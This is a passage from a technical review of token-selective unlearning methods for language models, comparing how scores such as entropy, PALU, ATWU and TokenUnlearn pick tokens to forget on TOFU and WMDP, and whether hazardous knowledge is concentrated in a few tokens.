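| "Trieste" | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| "in" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.026 |
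| "Quill", after "Ada" | 1 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| "reportedly" | 0 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.059 |

None of the scores selects only "Trieste". The noun mask also selects the repeated surname, and the assistants also select the memorised word "reportedly". The three confidence-based scores do worse. WGA gives the surname the highest weight, while the other two favour "reportedly" and rank "Trieste" below "in".

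### Entropy

Koh and colleagues propose entropy instead. They argue that a structural word such as "the" has few plausible alternatives, while a name or an occupation has many. Their weight for the token at position $t$ in an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$w_t=\frac{n\,H_t}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. The weights in each answer add up to $n$, so the method redistributes the forget loss among the tokens and keeps its overall scale.

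Entropy can distinguish between tokens that the model gave the same probability. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives the correct token a probability of 0.5. If the other half goes to one other token, the entropy is 1 bit. If it is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, the entropy is about 9.5 bits. But when the correct token has a probability of 0.98, the entropy can only range from 0.14 to 0.48 bits, so for a well-memorised fact, entropy adds little information beyond confidence. In the 1-billion-weight model that Koh and colleagues tested, the tokens labelled as informative had an average probability of 0.957 before unlearning. The method can partly offset this with a temperature setting, which flattens the probabilities before the entropy is calculated.

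When models with 1 and 3 billion weights had to forget 20 TOFU authors, only entropy weighting and NPO achieved a forget quality above 0.05. Entropy weighting reduced model utility less, by 3.5% and 3.7%, compared with 6.6% and 4.3% for NPO. On a 7-billion-weight model, entropy weighting achieved a forget quality of only about 0.01, and only NPO exceeded 0.05.

Koh and colleagues also checked whether the labelled tokens became as unlikely as in a model retrained without the forgotten authors. For the smallest model, their average probability was 0.415 after entropy weighting, the same as in the retrained model, and 0.578 after plain gradient ascent. A probability of 0.415 is surprisingly high for facts that were not in the retrained model's training data, so many labelled tokens must be guessable from context or be later pieces of a word that has already begun.

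On WMDP, entropy had no clear advantage over grammar. Koh and colleagues tuned every method so that accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 45% to about 35%. With this tuning, entropy weighting and a mask on named entities both lowered the biology score to 36.5%, compared with 39.8% for unweighted gradient ascent. The entity mask gave a lower cybersecurity score than entropy weighting, 28.6% compared with 29.8%.

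### Only the first tokens

A model writes one token at a time, so preventing it from starting an answer may be enough. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called PALU. PALU finds sensitive spans the same way Zhou and colleagues do, but applies the forget loss only to the first three tokens of each span. A second loss keeps the predictions for ordinary tokens close to those of the original model. The rest of each sensitive span contributes to neither loss.

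PALU also replaces gradient ascent, because lowering the probability of one token can move that probability to a synonym. PALU takes the 5,000 tokens that the original model ranked highest at that token's position and pulls their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, towards a common value. When Zhai and colleagues did this for only the highest-ranked token, model utility fell to almost zero.

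Acting on only the first token of each span gave worse model utility, and acting on more than three barely improved forgetting further. With ten TOFU authors to forget, PALU reached a forget quality of 0.71 on Llama-2-7B, and the method of Zhou and colleagues reached 0.63. Forget quality is a p-value, and values this high hardly separate the two methods. The difference in model utility is easier to interpret, since PALU scored 0.624, close to the 0.627 of a model never trained on the ten authors, while the other method scored 0.586.

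The result supports the earlier point that suppressing the first piece of a word may be enough. But PALU deliberately leaves the later tokens alone, so whatever the model learned about them may survive. This makes it closer to suppression than to removal. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that PALU also tends to overshoot, which can make the forgotten text less likely than ordinary text the model has never seen.

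### Conflict with the retain set

The methods so far choose tokens by some sign that they carry knowledge. Yüce and colleagues start from the reason for choosing at all, which is that forgetting structural tokens harms the retain set. They define the retain conflict of a token $i$ as

$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\left[R(\theta)-R^\star+\ell_f^i(\theta)-\ell_f^{\min}\right]$$

Here $R(\theta)$ is the retain loss, $R^\star$ is the lowest possible retain loss, $\ell_f^i$ is the forget loss on the token, and $\ell_f^{\min}$ is the lowest possible forget loss. The conflict is the loss that remains when a model does as well as possible at both keeping the retain set and forgetting the token. It is low for "Trieste", because a model can forget Quill's birthplace and still do well on every other text. It is high for "in", because a model needs that word to predict the retain texts.

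Their separation assumption is that a model can forget all the knowledge-bearing tokens in the forget set at once with a small total loss, but forgetting even one structural token causes a clearly larger loss. The recovery theorem concerns a joint search for the best model and the best set of tokens, with the number of tokens fixed in advance. If that number is no larger than the true number of knowledge-bearing tokens, every best solution selects only knowledge-bearing tokens. If the two numbers are equal, every best solution selects all of them.

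Suppose all the knowledge-bearing tokens together have a cost of at most 1, and any structural token has a cost of at least 3. Leaving tokens out never raises the cost, so a selection of only knowledge-bearing tokens has a cost of at most 1, while a selection that includes a structural token has a cost of at least 3, whatever else it contains. The best selection therefore contains no structural tokens.

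The theorem depends on the assumption, which Yüce and colleagues accept natural language may satisfy only approximately. The theorem also requires the developer to know what share of the tokens carries knowledge, and it applies to the best possible solution, which training may not find. In addition, the definition can count a token as knowledge-bearing even though it states no fact. For example, a model could stop predicting "reportedly" after "Ada Quill was" without harming the retain set, so the conflict for that token is low and it meets the definition.

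Calculating the conflict directly would require training a model for every token, so ATWU (*Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning*) learns an approximation. A small scorer uses a single weighted sum to turn the model's hidden representation of each token into a score between 0 and 1. Every score starts at 0.5. Training alternates between updating the model with the scores fixed and updating the scorer with the model fixed. One penalty pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, and another keeps their average near a chosen value so that the scorer can't select nothing.

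Memorisation also hampers the scorer. When Yüce and colleagues trained it on a model that still knew the forget set, it failed to find the answers because the model predicted them almost perfectly, which left the scorer too little to learn from. The same scorer worked on a model that had never seen the forget set. ATWU avoids this problem because the model forgets while the scorer is learning, but the scorer has to be updated less often than the model. In an earlier version of the code, updating the scorer once every five model steps gave a net unlearning score (explained below) of 66.6, compared with 35.4 when both were updated together.

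The scorer also needs enough text. ATWU scored only 29.5 when a 1-billion-parameter model had to forget just two TOFU authors. DPO, which trains the model to prefer an alternative answer such as a refusal, scored 72.2.

### Accuracy against labelled answers

Researchers test the scores directly by comparing them with labels that mark the words answering each TOFU question. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random labelled token above a random unlabelled one. The table gives it as a percentage, so 50 is no better than guessing.

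| Score | Yüce and colleagues | Koh and colleagues, SatImp labels | Koh and colleagues, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation ($p^\alpha$, as in WGA) | 33 | 50 or less | 46 |
| Assistant models and log-probability mask | 54–63 | – | – |
| Importance ($1-p$) | 67–68 | 66 | 54 |
| Noun mask | 67–68 | – | 62 (calculated) |
| Entropy | 67–68 | at least 72 | 58 |
| ATWU | 75 | – | – |

The log-probability mask selects tokens whose log-probability falls below a threshold.

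The saturation score $p^\alpha$ does worse than guessing because it rises with the model's confidence, while the labelled tokens tend to be ones the model is less confident about. Since $1-p$ falls with confidence, it ranks the tokens in exactly the reverse order, and the two AUROCs should add up to 100. The figures of 33 and about 67 do, as do 46 and 54. So a model's confidence contains some information about which tokens answer the question, but WGA uses it in the wrong direction for picking them out.

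The assistant models do surprisingly badly, given the arguments for comparing two models. One likely reason is that the comparison also selects memorised wording such as "reportedly", which the labels leave out. Yüce and colleagues show examples in which these masks cover large parts of an answer. Masks that wide would count as errors here, although some of the selected words may really be traces of the forget set.

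ATWU has the highest score, but 75 still means that a random unlabelled token outranks a random labelled one a quarter of the time.

### Why the labels matter

The two papers use different labels for the same TOFU answers. One question asks for the professions of Carmen Montenegro's parents, and the answer is that her mother worked as a waitress and her father was an optometrist. The SatImp labels, which Koh and colleagues use, mark both professions and also "mother" and "father". Yüce and colleagues use labels from Zhou and colleagues, whose instructions exclude "father" and "mother" from answers about their occupations. A score that gives "mother" a high weight therefore matches the SatImp labels but not those from Zhou and colleagues.

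Some answers have no obvious boundary between fact and phrasing. In an answer about what advice a fictional author would give, the SatImp labels mark most of the content words, including "draw lessons from", "own experiences", "acknowledge" and "appreciate".

The SatImp labels also contain errors. They list the keywords of each question and answer without spaces, so Koh and colleagues had to write rules to match the keywords to the text. A missing letter split the word "Immutable", and the article "a" broke up several phrases. The researchers corrected these two cases by hand. In another answer the keywords were out of order, and the rules marked the fragments "ther" and "the" as informative words.

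Koh and colleagues also had a model trained on TOFU answer each question again in one short phrase, and used that phrase as an alternative label. With these labels, every score moved closer to chance, and entropy's AUROC fell to 58. They judged the labels incomplete and kept the SatImp ones for their main analysis. They also say that entropy remained the best method, but the noun mask appears to have done better by their own figures. It selected 58.4% of the labelled tokens and 33.7% of the rest, which for a yes-or-no mask gives an AUROC of (100 + 58.4 − 33.7) / 2, or about 62.

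Entropy's advantage therefore depends on which labels are used. Entropy leads by at least 6 points with the SatImp labels, ties with importance and the noun mask in the other paper, and falls behind the noun mask with the automatic labels. The papers also calculate AUROC differently. Yüce and colleagues rank tokens within each answer, while Koh and colleagues draw one curve for the whole forget set. The only result that holds across all three comparisons is that the saturation score performs poorly.

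All these labels require a question, which the labeller uses to decide what counts as the answer. A technical document has no such question. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their approach may not suit WMDP, where the knowledge may be spread across many words.

### A loss that levels off

The second sum in the token-weighted loss depends on both the choice of tokens and the forget loss. With plain gradient ascent, the forget loss is $\log p$, which has no lower limit. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that a model can keep reducing it by lowering the token's own logit or by raising other tokens' logits, and raising other tokens' logits disturbs predictions unrelated to the fact.

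The saturated loss multiplies $\log p$ by a power of $p$:

$$\ell_f=p^\beta\log p$$

As $p$ approaches zero, the factor $p^\beta$ shrinks faster than $\log p$ grows in magnitude, so the product returns to zero. Its derivative is $p^{\beta-1}(1+\beta\log p)$, which is zero at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$, where the loss reaches its minimum of $-1/(e\beta)$.

When $\beta=1$, the loss reaches its minimum of −0.37 at $p=0.37$. A memorised token with $p=0.98$ has a loss of −0.02, so making it less likely lowers the loss at first. Below $p=0.37$ the loss rises again, to −0.05 at $p=0.01$, so there is no gain in making the token that unlikely. The plain loss keeps falling over that range, from −1 to −4.6. A smaller $\beta$ moves the minimum to a lower probability, for example to 0.14 when $\beta=0.5$.

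The minimum can't fully explain how the method behaves in practice. On TOFU, Yüce and colleagues used $\beta=7$ for ATWU, which puts the minimum at a probability of 0.87. A token with that probability would still be the model's first choice, yet ATWU removed most of the answers. This suggests that training treats $p^\beta$ as a fixed weight at each step, as Koh and colleagues do in their version of WGA. The loss then keeps lowering the token's probability, but more and more weakly.

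Plain gradient ascent pushes down the token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.02 when $p=0.98$ and 0.99 when $p=0.01$. The push is about fifty times stronger once the model has forgotten the token. With a fixed weight and $\beta=1$, the push is $p(1-p)$, which rises from 0.02 at $p=0.98$ to a peak of 0.25 at $p=0.5$, then falls to 0.01 at $p=0.01$. Because this push fades as the token becomes unlikely, it limits the damage to a structural token that the score selected by mistake.

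### Good labels need a good loss

Yüce and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a 1-billion-weight Llama model that had to forget 20 TOFU authors. A second language model graded the answers to several rewordings of each question. The forgetting score is the percentage by which unlearning reduced the worst-case grade on the forget set, and retain damage is the percentage by which it reduced the average grade on the retain set. Net unlearning quality is the forgetting score minus retain damage, with a minimum of zero. The grader agreed with human judges on about 96% of the 440 answers checked.

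| Token weights | Forget loss | Forgetting | Retain damage | Net quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Answer labels | Plain | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| None | Saturated | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Answer labels | Saturated | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| Importance (SatImp) | Saturated | 64.7 | 4.1 | 60.7 |
| ATWU | Plain | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| ATWU | Saturated | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
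| ATWU | Saturated, with the score in the exponent | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

The answer labels stand in for perfect token selection. With plain gradient ascent, they raise net quality from 24.8 to 39.5, slightly less than the saturated loss achieves without token selection. Using both raises it to 86.2, a gain of about 61 points, whereas their separate gains add up to only 31. Selecting the right tokens therefore helps much more when the loss also stops pushing the model to forget a token once it has done so.

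The other scores confirm that the plain loss limited the results. With that loss, entropy weighting reached 39.4 and the n-gram assistants 39.7, as good as the answer labels themselves, so better token selection could not have improved the results without a different loss.

A higher AUROC also doesn't guarantee better unlearning. ATWU's learned scores match the labels more closely than SatImp's importance weight, but with a saturated loss they did slightly worse, 58.5 against 60.7. ATWU moved ahead only when Yüce and colleagues also put the score into the exponent of the loss, replacing $p^\beta$ with $p^{\beta z}$. This change softens the treatment of tokens whose scores are still uncertain, and it added 19.6 points.

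Zhou and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with NPO. On Llama-2-7B, with ten authors to forget, NPO reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied NPO only to the words that ChatGPT had labelled, utility still fell by 74%. The loss on the other words rose even though NPO no longer acted on them, which shows that a weight of 0 does not protect a token. They then trained the model normally on those other words, and directly lowered the logits of the unwanted words instead of their probabilities. Utility reached 0.67, with the same forget quality as NPO.

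In other tests the labels did not help consistently. On a 3-billion-weight model with a retain term, they raised NPO's forget quality from 0.22 to 0.71 but reduced its utility from 0.60 to 0.44.

Yüce and colleagues ran each method once, so small differences between methods may be noise. Some methods score well without selecting any tokens. JensUn, which uses a different kind of loss for both forgetting and retaining, reached 82.8 on the same test of the 1-billion-weight model, above ATWU's 78.1. But the model's text became repetitive, and a grader comparing its replies with the original model's gave it a win rate of 23.5%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

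RMU is a stronger baseline. Earlier papers had found it weak on TOFU, but Yüce and colleagues tuned it as carefully as the other methods, and it reached 85.9 on a model with 8 billion weights, with little loss of general ability. ATWU reached 91.7, so on that test choosing the tokens added about 6 points over a well-tuned method that treats them all alike.

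## Whether hazardous knowledge sits in a few tokens

Every method that selects tokens assumes that some tokens matter much more than others. Wu and Zhou call it their central insight that "forgettable knowledge concentrates in a sparse subset of tokens". This is nearly true by design for TOFU's invented authors, because most answers give one fact in a short phrase. The WMDP forget set, however, consists of scientific articles, which were not written to give one fact per sentence.

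### Three separate claims

The idea that hazardous knowledge sits in a few tokens combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

- The trigger claim: a developer can make a model fail a test of hazardous knowledge by applying the forget loss to a small part of the forget set.
- The storage claim: a few tokens express the knowledge so fully that a model which can no longer predict them has lost the knowledge, however someone asks for it.
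- The rarity claim: these tokens are rare in ordinary text or have high surprisal, so a score can find them without labels.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write nonsense whenever the name of the invented novelist Ada Quill appears. The model then fails every question that names her, as the trigger claim predicts. But if it still gives her name when asked which novelist was born in Trieste, the storage claim is false for her name. The rarity claim can fail separately, since the fact to remove may be expressed by an ordinary word such as "Historical".

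"A few tokens" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a small share of the positions in a text or a short list of words. In "Take the tablet an hour before breakfast", the word "before" carries an important fact, but in most other sentences it doesn't. A method that scores each position could select "before" here and ignore it elsewhere, whereas a keyword list would have to select every occurrence or none.

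### A twentieth of the forget set

The best evidence for the trigger claim comes from Pal and colleagues. WMDP's developers supply about 25,000 articles for unlearning, but standard experiments use only the first 600 for each field. Pal and colleagues ran unlearning on the model Zephyr-7B with random subsets of 10%, 5% and 1% of these. They measured unlearning effectiveness as 100 minus the model's percentage accuracy on the WMDP questions. The ideal score is 75, because random guessing gets 25% of the questions right.

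| Biology articles used | Passes through them | Effectiveness, RMU | MMLU, RMU | Effectiveness, NPO | MMLU, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 35.35 | 58.48 | 35.35 | 58.48 |
| All 600 | about 1 | 69.46 | 57.48 | 74.11 | 52.20 |
| Random 10% | about 10 | 72.43 | 56.66 | 74.50 | 50.69 |
| Random 5% | about 20 | 72.03 | 56.69 | 72.47 | 54.12 |

With RMU, 30 articles worked at least as well as 600. In cybersecurity, effectiveness was nearly the same with a random 5% of the articles (73.32) as with all of them (73.57). RMU still worked with 1%, or six articles, while NPO needed about 5%.

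Using fewer articles did not reduce the amount of training. One pass through 600 articles, 10 passes through 60 and 20 passes through 30 all expose the model to 600 articles' worth of text. With six articles, RMU needed more than 70 passes to match the results from the larger sets. The experiment therefore shows that unlearning needs only a few different texts, but it doesn't show that the number of updates can be small.

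The choice of articles hardly mattered. Pal and colleagues also selected articles by gradient size and by how typical their hidden representations were, but any gains over random selection were small and mostly within the variation between random subsets.

Thirty articles, let alone six, are unlikely to state the answers to more than a fraction of the biology questions, so the model must have become worse at facts that the unlearning texts never mentioned. The Harry Potter test in MUSE shows this more directly. The original model scored 99.6 for reproducing passages from the novels. RMU lowered the score to 5.4 with the full forget set and to 4.0 with only a random 5% of it. A model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3, so RMU lowered the score too far in both cases.

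Pal and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks, or the ways of scoring them, are surprisingly simple. They suspect that most of the forget texts are redundant because they are so closely related, and they expect the effect would be smaller with independent texts.

This is plausible, but related texts can repeat the same facts or share only a subject and its vocabulary. Six articles can hardly repeat the facts in the other 594, so the shared subject is the likelier explanation. If so, the benchmark is easy because a model can pass it by becoming bad at a whole area of biology. MMLU scores would barely fall, since most MMLU questions are about other subjects. Li and colleagues saw this pattern with CUT, the first version of RMU, which reduced performance in introductory virology far more than it reduced MMLU scores.

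### Keywords without sentences

To explain why small subsets are enough, Pal and colleagues tested whether unlearning works with the technical vocabulary alone. They asked o1, an OpenAI model, to mark every word related to chemistry, biology or disease in the biology articles. They then deleted the other words and ran RMU on the marked ones, kept in their original order. At every subset size, the keywords produced most of the effect of the full articles. Pal and colleagues infer that a small number of high-impact words may drive unlearning.

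The experiment supports the trigger claim less firmly than the subset results do. It lacks a control in which RMU trains on an equal number of other words from the same articles, so it is unclear whether the keywords matter or almost any words from these articles would work. The keyword runs also lasted 300 passes, compared with 20 for the 5% subset of whole articles, though each pass covered much less text. Pal and colleagues report the test only for RMU and biology.

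The keywords are also numerous and not specifically hazardous. A biomedical article is full of words related to biology or disease, and o1 was not instructed to identify which of them were dangerous. One sample passage is about the bacteria doctors most often find in urine cultures, and its keywords include ordinary medical terms.

Pal and colleagues also counted how many of the full set's keywords appear in each subset. A random 5% of the articles contained about 14% of them, which they consider a surprisingly large share and a likely reason why small subsets work. But any 5% sample of articles will contain more than 5% of the distinct words, because common words recur across articles. The model also failed on nearly the whole test even though the other 86% of the keywords were missing from the subset, so its failure must have spread from the words in the subset to related ones.

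The keyword lists contain the names of bacteria, drugs and diseases, but no statements about them, such as which drug treats which disease. Training on these lists gives a model no particular facts to unlearn, so a model that stops answering questions afterwards has probably learned to treat the vocabulary differently.

### Forgotten facts or forbidden words

Several tests help distinguish a model that has lost facts from one that fails when it meets certain words, and the simplest is to read what the model writes. When Pal and colleagues asked their unlearned models to continue the passage about urine cultures, all produced nonsense, whether the unlearning had used the full forget set, a 5% subset or only keywords. A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should be able to continue a passage about ordinary medicine.

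Pal and colleagues also attacked the RMU models with adversarial prompts. With the full forget set, accuracy on the biology questions had fallen from 64.7% to 30.5%, and the attack raised it to 52.3%, restoring 64% of the loss. With the 5% subset, accuracy had fallen to 28.0%, and the attack raised it to 48.7%, restoring 57% of the loss. An adversarial prompt is unlikely to supply the answers itself, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the model. This counts against the storage claim for RMU, whatever the size of the forget set. One apparent drawback of small subsets is that in some tests the knowledge returned more readily when the model was trained further.

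Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner demonstration, using ordinary history, in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They tried to make a 3-billion-weight Llama model forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. In one version, every forget question named the Challenger, and the retain questions were about other space missions. After applying RMU, they asked the model ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which carmaker produces a car called the Challenger. The model answered all ten with gibberish.

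They then repeated the questions with "challenger" in lower case. The model now gave plausible but often wrong answers, and it correctly named Dodge as the carmaker. Since the two spellings are different tokens, Peleg and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a filter for the capitalised form.

Most of the facts survived RMU. Direct questions recovered 23 of the 25 from the original model, but only one after RMU. When Peleg and colleagues added questions that identify the disaster by its date or other clues without naming the shuttle, the total rose to 20. This suggests that a single word was enough to trigger the failure, even though the knowledge was not stored in that word.

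The result depends partly on the method and the training data. When NPO was used with the same training questions, adding indirect questions raised the number of facts recovered from four to seven, a much smaller increase. The data also encouraged the shortcut, because "Challenger" appeared only in questions to be forgotten. Peleg and colleagues built a richer training set that included harmless uses of the word and reversed questions whose answer is the disaster. Forgetting then became more reliable with most methods, but direct and indirect questions still recovered 17 of the 25 facts from RMU's model.

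A similar trigger appears in models unlearned on WMDP. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) replaced one wrong option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU with a term from the forget set. The right answer stays the same, so a model that had lost only hazardous facts should do about as well as before. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. For models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, accuracy changed by less than two points. Hu and colleagues suggest that these three methods make the model assign the inserted terms a low probability, which makes the wrong option easier to reject.

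In BLUR, NPO with a KL retain term gained about two points, but in the similar experiment by Dang, Hoang and colleagues it degraded even more than RMU. The two teams trained their own models and inserted different terms, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Only RMU's sensitivity to single terms appears in both experiments.

### Selecting a fifth of the tokens

The experiments with articles and keywords did not select individual positions in a text. Wu and Zhou did, with a method called TokenUnlearn. It hides part of the context and measures how much the prediction of each token changes:

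$$\Delta_t=\left|\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p(x_t\mid \tilde{x}_{<t})\right|$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{<t}$ is the preceding text with some words masked. Wu and Zhou mask the nouns in the question on TOFU and noun phrases in the article on WMDP. A large change means the token depends on the masked words, which they take as a sign that it carries the targeted knowledge. They rescale this score and the token's entropy to the same range and combine them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The forget loss then applies only to the top-scoring 20% of tokens in each text. A softer version gives every token a graded weight.

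A token can depend heavily on the question without carrying the fact the question asks for. Suppose the question is "Where was Ada Quill born?" and the answer is "Ada Quill was reportedly born in Trieste." Masking the nouns in the question removes the clue that the answer should begin with "Ada", so the probability of "Ada" might fall from 0.9 to 0.001, for a score of 6.8. The probability of "Trieste" might fall only from 0.98 to 0.95, for a score of 0.03, because the answer has already repeated the name. The method would then select the name and miss the birthplace. It would work better for "She was born in Trieste", where the name appears only in the question. TOFU's answers often repeat the author's name, so this weakness could affect many of them.

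Even so, selection improved the results on WMDP. The table gives each score twice, first with the loss computed on all tokens and then on only the top 20%.

| Model and method | Biology accuracy (%) | Cybersecurity accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, NPO | 34.7 → 32.8 | 25.5 → 24.8 | 54.8 → 56.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, RMU | 36.3 → 35.6 | 29.9 → 25.4 | 50.3 → 54.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B, NPO | 42.6 → 40.8 | 28.0 → 25.4 | 57.1 → 61.6 |
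| Qwen-3-8B, RMU | 42.4 → 42.0 | 30.2 → 26.2 | 57.5 → 62.3 |

Before unlearning, Llama scored 64.1% on biology and 57.9% on MMLU, and Qwen scored 75.9% and 66.3%. Wu and Zhou also tested gradient ascent and its weighted form, WGA. Selecting tokens mainly reduced the damage to general knowledge, raising MMLU by an average of 2.6 points across the two models and four methods. It also improved forgetting slightly, lowering biology accuracy by an average of 1.3 points. Graded weights were less consistent. For gradient ascent on Llama, biology accuracy was about a point higher with them than with no weighting.

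These results fit the trigger claim, since unlearning with a fifth of the tokens worked as well as unlearning with all of them. But Wu and Zhou do not report a comparison with a random 20%, so the results do not show that the score is a good way to choose the tokens. Dropping four-fifths of the forget terms also changes the balance between forgetting and retaining. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that selection changes the size of the gradient and say that this is intentional. A random selection would change it too, and might produce some of the same gain on MMLU. Pal and colleagues found that random articles worked as well as carefully chosen ones, and the same could be true of tokens.

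The choice of 20% comes from TOFU. Wu and Zhou varied the share with WGA and measured how much of the exact answers the model could still reproduce. Selecting 10% of the tokens left the forgetting incomplete, and 20% gave the best results on both the forget set and the retain set. At 60%, the retain score had fallen to about 0.63 and the forget score had risen to about 0.13. This is close to what WGA achieved on Llama-2-7B with every token, 0.64 and 0.13. (The text names Llama as the model for this test and the figure caption names Qwen, but the numbers fit Llama better.)

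An optimum of 20% is plausible for short answers with one fact each, but it is weak evidence about the best share for scientific articles. Wu and Zhou used the same share on WMDP and report no test of other values there, so their experiment would not reveal if the relevant share in those articles were 5% or 60%.

Wu and Zhou also suggest that larger models may encode knowledge more sparsely across tokens. Their evidence is that selection improved WGA's retain score on TOFU by 5.7% for Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights, but by 19.0% for Qwen-3-8B. They caution that this is not a controlled comparison. Their table also shows an improvement of only 5.8% for Llama-2-7B, which is nearly as large as Qwen, so the difference seems to depend more on model family than on size.

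### A theorem that starts from the separation

Wu and Zhou support the method with a theorem about signal and noise. Each token $i$ in a text of $T$ tokens contributes a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which it pushes the model's weights. The update is the weighted sum $\hat g=\sum_i\omega_i g_i$. They suppose that some directions in the space of weights, called $\mathcal U$, remove the targeted knowledge, and that all directions perpendicular to these mainly disturb other knowledge. With $P$ for the part of the update that lies in a given set of directions, the signal-to-noise ratio is

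$$\text{SNR}(\hat g)=\frac{\lVert P_{\mathcal U}\,\hat g\rVert^2}{\lVert P_{\mathcal U^\perp}\,\hat g\rVert^2}$$

According to the theorem, this ratio improves when the weights concentrate on a set $\mathcal K$ of knowledge-critical tokens. If all tokens are equally noisy, it improves by a factor of roughly $T/|\mathcal K|$. For example, selecting the 20 critical tokens in a 100-token text would make the ratio about five times better.

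The result follows almost directly from the definition of $\mathcal K$. Wu and Zhou assume that the average gradient of every critical token lies entirely in $\mathcal U$ and that of every other token lies entirely outside it. The other tokens then contribute no signal on average, so removing them can only help. But to explain why selection works, the theorem would have to show whether tokens separate in this way, and it assumes that they do. Yüce and colleagues also had to assume a separation, though a different one, for their recovery theorem.

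Real tokens may not separate so neatly. Making "Trieste" less likely after "born in" could also weaken what the model knows about other people born there, so the gradient of a critical token would lie partly outside $\mathcal U$. The words "born in" could also help connect Quill with her birthplace, so leaving them out would lose some signal. Researchers could check this by measuring the gradients of labelled tokens, but Wu and Zhou do not report doing so. Their argument that the masking score identifies critical tokens has the same gap, because it assumes that the masked words mainly affect predictions of tokens in $\mathcal K$.

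The fivefold improvement predicted in the example is also only a rough expectation, even if the tokens do separate. The proof derives an upper limit on the noise with all tokens and another with selected tokens, then divides one by the other. The actual noise with all tokens could be far below its limit, so the ratio of the limits does not determine the ratio of the actual amounts.

### Ordinary words and shared science

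The argument that hazardous knowledge sits in a few tokens is strongest when it excludes common words such as "the". Wan and colleagues point out that these words appear in any forget text, and few people would say they hold dangerous knowledge. The TOFU experiment by Yüce and colleagues also supports the argument. Limiting a saturated loss to the labelled answer words more than doubled net unlearning quality, in a test that included reworded questions as well as the exact text. But the experiment concerned separate facts about invented people, each with a question that defined the answer.

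The words that matter in a procedure are much harder to identify. A patient might be told, "Take one tablet an hour before breakfast, wait two days, and double the dose only if the pain has not gone." The useful information is in the amounts, the order and the conditions. "Before", "two", "only if" and "not" are all common words, and a noun mask would miss them all. The advice would change if "before" became "after", but not if "tablet" became "pill".

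A defender of concentration would be right that only a few positions in this sentence matter, but they matter because of the words around them. A model that can't predict "before" in this sentence may still have learned that the medicine works best on an empty stomach, and could infer the timing from that. The storage claim therefore holds only if each sentence has a few decisive positions and the model can't get the same knowledge another way.

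A procedure can also be spread across several articles. One might describe a technique, another the conditions under which it fails, and a third how to check the result. Someone who knew all three could do something that none of the articles describes. Marking the important tokens in each article separately would miss this hazard, because it comes from the combination.

Hazardous knowledge also overlaps with harmless science. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. This is an ordinary medical question, but biosecurity researchers also study the drug's active ingredient. The same word can therefore belong to the forget set in one sentence and the retain set in another, and Hu and colleagues say it is unclear what a well-unlearned model should answer.

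Hu and colleagues tested a simpler kind of overlap by joining a forget question and an unrelated harmless question in one prompt. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question appeared in the unlearned model's reply. On WMDP with NPO, this score was 0.19 when the harmless question stood alone and 0.06 in the joint prompt. With gradient ascent, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06. They conclude that forget-set content in a prompt harms the model's use of knowledge it should have kept.

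However, the paper gives no baseline overlap score for the original model on the joint prompts. That model might also write less about the harmless question when it has two questions to answer, so unlearning may not explain all of the fall in overlap. The test with altered exam options is stronger evidence, because the question and the right answer stay the same.

Which tokens count as knowledge-bearing also depends on the overlap between the forget set and the retain set. *DUSK*, by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, starts from the usual standard for unlearning, a model retrained on the retain set alone. That model would still know any fact that appears in both sets, so the unlearned model should too. The benchmark tests this with documents that contain both shared and unique knowledge. By this standard, a name or date in the forget set should be forgotten only if no retain document mentions it,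 so a score computed from the forget text alone cannot determine which tokens to target.

### Rare or surprising words

The rarity claim remains untested for hazardous text. None of the unlearning studies discussed here compared the surprisal or corpus frequency of the words that convey dangerous knowledge with that of other words in the same documents. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from TOFU.

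That evidence gives surprisal little support when the model already knows the facts. Before unlearning, the smallest model that Koh and colleagues tested gave the labelled answer tokens an average probability equivalent to a surprisal of only 0.06 bits. These tokens are not surprising in the ordinary sense, though they still tend to be somewhat less predictable than the others.

The closest thing to a test on WMDP is another article-selection method that Pal and colleagues tried, based on a score called Min-K% Prob. The score is the average log-probability of the 40% of tokens in an article that the model rates least likely. A high score means that even these tokens are fairly predictable, which suggests that the model has memorised the article. When Pal and colleagues used RMU on the 5% of biology articles with the highest scores, effectiveness was 69.48, compared with an average of 72.03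 for random subsets (standard deviation 1.78). Across both fields and both methods, selecting articles by this score had no consistent advantage over selecting them at random.

This is weak evidence for or against the rarity claim. The score selected whole articles, so the forget loss still acted on every word in them, surprising or not. The score also favoured articles with low surprisal, and Pal and colleagues report no run with the most surprising ones.

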